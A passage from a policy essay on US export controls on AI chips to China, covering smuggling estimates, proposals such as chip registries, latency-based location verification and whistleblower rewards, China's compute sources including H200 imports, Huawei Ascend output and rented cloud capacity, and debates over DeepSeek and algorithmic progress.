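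Grunewald and Aird estimated that the registry and inspections would cost BIS $10 million to $12 million a year and require about one full-time employee at each exporting company. They expected cloud companies to object to central monitoring, and replied that businesses own nearly all of these chips and that the US already tracks some radioactive devices similarly. Bad data is a more serious problem, because a smuggler can lie to the registry or never report to it, so Grunewald and Aird also wanted inspections. Chips bought inside the US and smuggled straight out would never enter the registry.

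They also wanted about $50 million more a year for BIS and suggested studying four further measures. One was a licence that BIS would normally grant if the seller inspected the buyer's premises and had staff in the US approve the sale. They guessed that all six measures together would cut the chance of a determined effort smuggling more than 25,000 chips in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less, but they didn't show how they got that number.

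By 2024 Grunewald was emphasising technology more. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* (2024), he and Samuel Hammond wrote that BIS agents were enforcing the controls with little more than Google searches and giant spreadsheets. Licence requests had doubled in ten years to 40,000 a year, while BIS's core budget had stayed flat after inflation. They proposed charging fees for some licence applications, so that the budget would grow with the workload, and using machine learning to process applications and spot unusual shipments. The Substrate returned to this idea in a 2026 post, *BIS should use AI to control AI chips*, which cites the Supermicro case as a reason BIS needs more capacity. Reletter's *The Substrate* summarises the post.

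The 2025 paper keeps a simpler version of the registry. The owner of a batch of chips would have to notify BIS when more than 100 of them changed hands or moved within three months, if a foreign company or place was involved. Grunewald and Fist drafted the rule, modelling it on one for thermal cameras, and say that BIS could adopt it without new powers or money. Their draft doesn't make clear whether the 100 chips are counted per seller or per buyer. In the 2023 model, each shell company bought only about 100 chips a year, so those companies would never cross the threshold if BIS counted per buyer.

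The bigger change is replacing the inspectors with location verification. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird called location tracking built into the chips a "more severe alternative" to the registry, and thought such features might become necessary later. The 2025 version is milder, since the owner decides when to run the check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip look further away, but can't speed it up.

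This would deal with the dummy servers, whose stickers can't answer a message, provided that each chip holds a secret key that proves which chip is answering. The chip designer would have to write a firmware update and set up servers in several countries. Grunewald and Fist think this would cost less than sending people to data centres, though they give no figure.

Nvidia has opposed building controls into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. That argument is strong against a switch that lets someone else turn a chip off, but much weaker against Grunewald and Fist's design, which reveals a rough location and gives the designer no access to other data. Still, any new firmware can have flaws, and foreign buyers may not believe that location is all it reveals.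 Nvidia later built optional software that can report where chips are. This weakens any claim that location checks can't be done safely, but a smuggler will not install optional software. A location check works only if buyers who fail it lose access to more chips, and even then it doesn't recover chips that have already been smuggled.

### Informants and fines

Smuggling on this scale involves many people, some of whom might report it for money. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to copy the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The SEC has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. Foreigners could claim rewards too, since most violations probably happen abroad. Grunewald and Fist would also allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's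 behalf and keeps part of the money. In fiscal year 2022, such suits brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

Fines would pay for the rewards. Grunewald and Fist worry that BIS could get too many trivial reports, and suggest a $1 million minimum for violations to qualify for a reward. Collecting the fines may be harder. BIS got $300 million from Seagate, an established company, for selling hard drives to Huawei, but a shell company in Malaysia has little to take. The rewards will therefore work best against server makers and distributors with real assets. The Supermicro allegations suggest that rewards could still be very useful within that limit.

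The same problem affects their case for a bigger BIS. They wanted Congress to grant the White House's request of $313 million for fiscal year 2026, an increase of $122 million. They calculate that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties on 2,100 H100s a year, under 2% of their smuggling estimate for 2024. Those penalties would have to average about $58,000 a chip, roughly double the price of an H100, and BIS would have to collect them from companies it can reach.

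### Choosing the buyers

Under all of these measures, almost anyone in a permitted country can buy the chips, and the aim is to catch any that are later diverted. In 2026 The Substrate proposed a stricter approach, in which exporters could sell only to importers that the US had authorised as trustworthy.

The US had already tried something related with the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies could get chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were barred from getting them. Everyone else was in Tier 2, where the rules capped imports but large companies could apply for a special status if they met security conditions.

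Small buyers in Tier 2 faced much less scrutiny. Each company could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, worth about $42.5 million. The essay on rebuilding.tech points out that there was no limit for the country as a whole, and calls this exception the likely weakest link in the controls because shell companies are so cheap. Just 83 shell companies could have bought all 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024. The essay proposes lowering the limit to 200 chips, which would raise the number of shell companies needed to 700. That would make smuggling harder but still feasible. A list of authorised importers closes the gap more directly, since a new shell company can buy nothing until someone has vetted it.

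The list would also avoid ranking whole countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Tier 2 countries would resent being kept behind and would either try to join the top tier or move closer to China. With the list, a reliable company in Malaysia could qualify regardless of what Washington thought of Malaysia. But BIS, already short of staff, would have to judge every applicant, and a respectable buyer can still divert chips. If Bloomberg's reporting is right, the buyer in the Supermicro case was the kind of company that might have got onto the list.

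The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy*, the administration turned instead to closer scrutiny of countries where chip shipments were surging. In early 2026 BIS considered a new global rule and then withdrew it. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the rule was likely to require even buyers of 1,000 chips to show a business record from before October 2022, explain where their money came from and disclose any owners linked to China. These requirements come close to vetting importers, and the one for a business record would stop smugglers from using newly created companies.

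### What Washington has done

Grunewald has advised tightening the controls. In *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, an article for the AI Policy Bulletin, Grunewald called ending widespread smuggling "a crucial first step" if the US is serious about outcompeting China.

Grunewald has got part of the funding he wanted for BIS. In March 2025 the White House budget office said it would block about $20 million of BIS's funds, more than a tenth of its budget (Axios, 2025). The White House then asked for the $313 million, and Congress settled on about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, a little over a third of the requested increase. BIS's tools are still outdated. In a May 2026 letter to the head of BIS, Senator Banks complained that "antiquated" software and databases had long held the agency back (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

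BIS also has new work because the administration now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under licence, with conditions on who may use the chips. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* warns that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips have arrived, because Chinese companies would be enforcing the conditions on themselves. Monitoring more licensed trade will take more staff, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* also notes.

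Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. It would require location verification on controlled chips within six months, and exporters would have to tell BIS when they could no longer confirm that a chip was outside the countries of concern. The bill was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create the whistleblower programme and fund it from fines, much as Grunewald and Fist recommend.

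Pressure on Nvidia rose sharply at the end of 2026. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee with regret that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the 50,000 missing chips, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

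Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). On Grunewald's account, both claims could be true. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

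## How much compute China gets and whether the controls work

Smuggling is only one of the ways China gets AI chips. In early 2026 Grunewald forecast how much computing power the country would acquire that year from all of them. His answer was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300-equivalent is the processing power of one B300, a top Nvidia chip of the Blackwell generation. He expected it to come from these sources:

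- Nvidia H200s imported legally, about 60% of the total, or 190,000 B300-equivalents.
- Huawei's Ascend chips made in China, about 25%, or 80,000.
- Smuggled chips, plus Ascends that Huawei gets made abroad through front companies, the remaining 15%, or just under 50,000.

This would be enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once. But a single data centre campus Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to hold over 300,000 B300-equivalents.

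Grunewald called these estimates "quite rough". The shares don't match the ratios between his median estimates for the separate sources, probably because those estimates are skewed, so their medians don't add up to the median of the total.

### The H200s that mostly didn't arrive

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licences to sell it to China case by case instead of refusing them outright. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff.

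*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs agents received orders that same month to block H200s. The US required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations overseas. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, and in July a US official still called the exports "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

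In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of H200 chips. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. It then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

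At around $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B300 has about 3.4 times the processing power of an H100 or H200, so this is about 24,000 B300-equivalents, an eighth of what Grunewald expected for the year. The few chips that arrived before the summer add little to that total. He had given a 10% chance to a scenario with almost no H200 imports, which is close to what happened. He was right that Washington would allow the sales, but he underestimated the chance that Beijing would refuse them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China would rather build up demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

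The missing H200s also point to a flaw in how Grunewald modelled smuggling. He set it as a share of the supply from other sources, so when legal imports fall, his estimate of smuggling falls too. If the share were a tenth, for example, losing 190,000 B300-equivalents of H200s would also remove 19,000 B300-equivalents of smuggled chips. In reality, he expects smuggling to rise when legal imports fall, since companies that can't buy chips legally have more reason to smuggle them.

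His forecast for smuggling was already low. Even if all of the remaining 15% were smuggled chips, that would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, half of ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025. A drop that large was somewhat plausible if H200s were about to arrive in bulk, but it is much less plausible now.

### Huawei's memory problem

An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. HBM feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks. Grunewald assumed that Huawei would have 7 million stacks for 2026, and that 70% of chips would survive packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. That gives

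7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 chips.

He estimates that Huawei would have had enough processor dies for over 3 million, so memory sets the limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis agrees that dies are plentiful. It expected SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of them, to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei would need at most a third of that capacity to make millions of dies.

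The number of stacks is much less certain. If Huawei had only 2 million, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the same formula would give 175,000 chips. Some of this uncertainty exists because nobody outside Huawei knows how much foreign memory it has left. The company stockpiled this memory before the US restricted HBM sales and has smuggled more since.

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and broke the number down by the memory they use:

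| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | a cheaper, slower type, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The chips with HBM add up to 750,000, fairly close to Grunewald's 600,000. The other half of Epoch's total comes from Huawei's 950PR, which avoids the bottleneck. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic, so slower memory does less harm. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it is a poor substitute in most other work.

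Epoch converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 260,000 B300-equivalents. This is over three times what Grunewald's shares imply for Ascends made in China, though some of the difference may come from how Epoch and Grunewald convert between chips. Adding the H200s brings the total to more than 280,000 before counting any smuggled chips. So his forecast of 320,000 could be about right even though he was badly wrong about where the chips would come from. The total overstates the Ascends' usable compute, because it counts only theoretical processing power, and Huawei's software gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does.

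Grunewald expects Chinese production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, expands its HBM output. In *High-Bandwidth Memory*, his February 2026 article for AI Frontiers, he argues that gaps in the export rules are helping China catch up. Epoch projects that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China made that year, its output would reach about 11%. China would then have many times more computing power, so memory matters even if no plausible amount of it would close Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

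One of his older IAPS reports is a primer on AI chip making in China, written to help people forecast its progress. Another is about whether powerful gaming graphics cards undermine the controls. IAPS says it covers three scenarios in which China stockpiles such cards, and what AI capabilities each might allow. Gaming cards have little memory and lack the fast links that join data-centre chips, so they are much better suited to running modest models than to training large ones. His 2026 forecast doesn't estimate their share separately.

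### Chips that China rents

The forecast reasonably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since the companies don't own them, but this omits a lot of computing power. Grunewald cites an estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is Oracle's largest customer, and that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That cluster would equal more than three-quarters of what he expected China to acquire in the year.

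King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. King still thought the controls on sales were working on the whole. But if a Chinese company can rent the chips it isn't allowed to buy, controls on sales mostly affect where the chips are and who can switch them off. That matters in a crisis or a war, but much less to a company that wants to train a model this year.

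Grunewald described this kind of renting as entirely legal, and until November 2026 BIS had no rule aimed specifically at it. The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is a total processing score of 12 million, or around 760 H100s. The threshold also applies across data centres that work together as one, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting up a cluster.

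Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer's parent company is headquartered in the US. This ends licence-free sales of H100s to Malaysian and Singaporean companies, which had made shell companies there so useful to smugglers.

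BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. If that estimate is roughly right, Chinese demand for rented chips was many times larger than the legal H200 trade. The rule could matter more than anything BIS did about H200s, but only if BIS can find out who a data centre's customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a front company in another country, much as smugglers buy chips through one.

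### What Grunewald thinks the controls achieve

In a 2025 exchange on the EA Forum, Grunewald made much of his case that leaky controls still work. Someone had argued in a post there that chip policy hardly matters. The poster reasoned that if AI takes off soon, it is too late to change who has the chips. If progress is slow, the poster argued, the benefits go to whoever makes the best use of AI, wherever the chips are, and in any case chips will end up with whoever can profit most from them.

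Grunewald replied that a change to the rules on chips in 2025 could start to affect Chinese AI models in 2027, while a change to the rules on chip-making equipment would take until about 2030. He also thought that ownership of chips affects who benefits from AI. Chinese developers have less compute, so they train models that need less of it. Chinese companies face barriers to using ChatGPT or Claude and rely largely on domestic models, so the developers' shortage of compute holds them back too.

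The author expected Chinese investment to overcome the equipment problem within a decade or so, which Grunewald thought too optimistic. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China's main hope for a domestic supplier, SMEE, was 23 years old and had not yet produced even the previous generation of machine. Grunewald expected China to lack EUV machines for at least five more years, and plausibly until well into the 2030s. SMIC can get around this by printing each layer in several passes with older machines, but that lowers output and wastes more chips.

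The author added a note to the post saying that Grunewald's points "should materially change the conclusions". The author now thought that export controls probably did matter, but still doubted that policies to move chip production to the US would. Grunewald won the argument about manufacturing convincingly. On renting, the author also conceded that the practical problems were serious and that Chinese companies could not get large amounts of compute. ByteDance's cluster suggests that this concession went too far, at least until the rule of November 2026. One of the author's objections also still holds: if AI takes off before 2030, equipment controls that start to have a real effect in 2030 will come too late.

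### DeepSeek

The most famous evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's V3, which roughly matched GPT-4. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training the model for just $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently.

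Heim and Huang pointed out at the time that it was too early to say the controls had failed, because real restrictions on AI chips only began in October 2023, when BIS banned the H800s that DeepSeek used. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also notes that DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive, but a company with ten times as many chips would gain even more from the same efficient methods.

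By April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, the controls had had much longer to work. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei so that the model would run on Ascend chips, and that Huawei promised "full support". Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this didn't prove that China no longer needed Nvidia, although some took it that way. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters couldn't establish how the official knew. If the claim is true, V4 is evidence that smuggling matters and that Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips enough to break the rules for them.

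DeepSeek also lacked the compute to serve V4 to large numbers of customers. The Council on Foreign Relations said this made the model's low price irrelevant for the time being. It credited US controls with helping to produce a seven-month American lead, and thought closing the loopholes could extend that lead to years. In 2026, Grunewald similarly estimated that the US was seven to eight months ahead.

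The length of the American lead isn't enough to show how much the controls contributed to it, because American companies also had more money and started earlier, and Chinese developers can learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The shortage at DeepSeek is better evidence, because it connects a lack of chips directly to something the company couldn't do. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones. American labs also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is hard to measure.

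### Self-sufficiency and better algorithms

Critics also worry that the controls encourage China to build up its own chip industry. According to Jordamøn, Chinese planners learned from each change of policy that Washington could cut off American chips at any time. China launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, and Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic makers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in a May interview that his company had conceded the Chinese market and that Huawei and others were likely to thrive (Zafar, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*), though he had a commercial interest in looser rules.

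The controls have very likely increased Chinese demand for Chinese chips. It is less clear that they started the push for self-sufficiency, because the 2024 fund was the third of its kind and the first two came before October 2022. Easing the rules did not slow that push either, since Beijing turned away most of the H200s the US offered.

More demand also doesn't remove the limits on supply. Ascend prices rose by about 20% in the spring of 2026 as big Chinese companies placed bulk orders, which suggests Huawei couldn't make enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. So far, the controls have lost Nvidia a market without giving China a comparable supply of chips. The critics' argument is stronger over the long term, because if Chinese industry eventually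 mastered EUV, the US would have no useful controls left.

Another challenge comes from inside the American industry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. A cluster of 100,000 would then need

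10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. ChinaTalk published two independent estimates of all the AI compute China has, and both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A big Chinese company could probably get hold of 100,000, so the controls are unlikely to stop it from carrying out a training run of this size.

This weakens the simplest argument for the controls, that China can't train frontier models without more chips. It weakens Grunewald's version less, because his is about the compute available to the whole industry. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a lab that can run ten times as many experiments will probably find better algorithms sooner. But algorithms also leak through papers, departing employees and the models themselves, which export controls on chips don't prevent.
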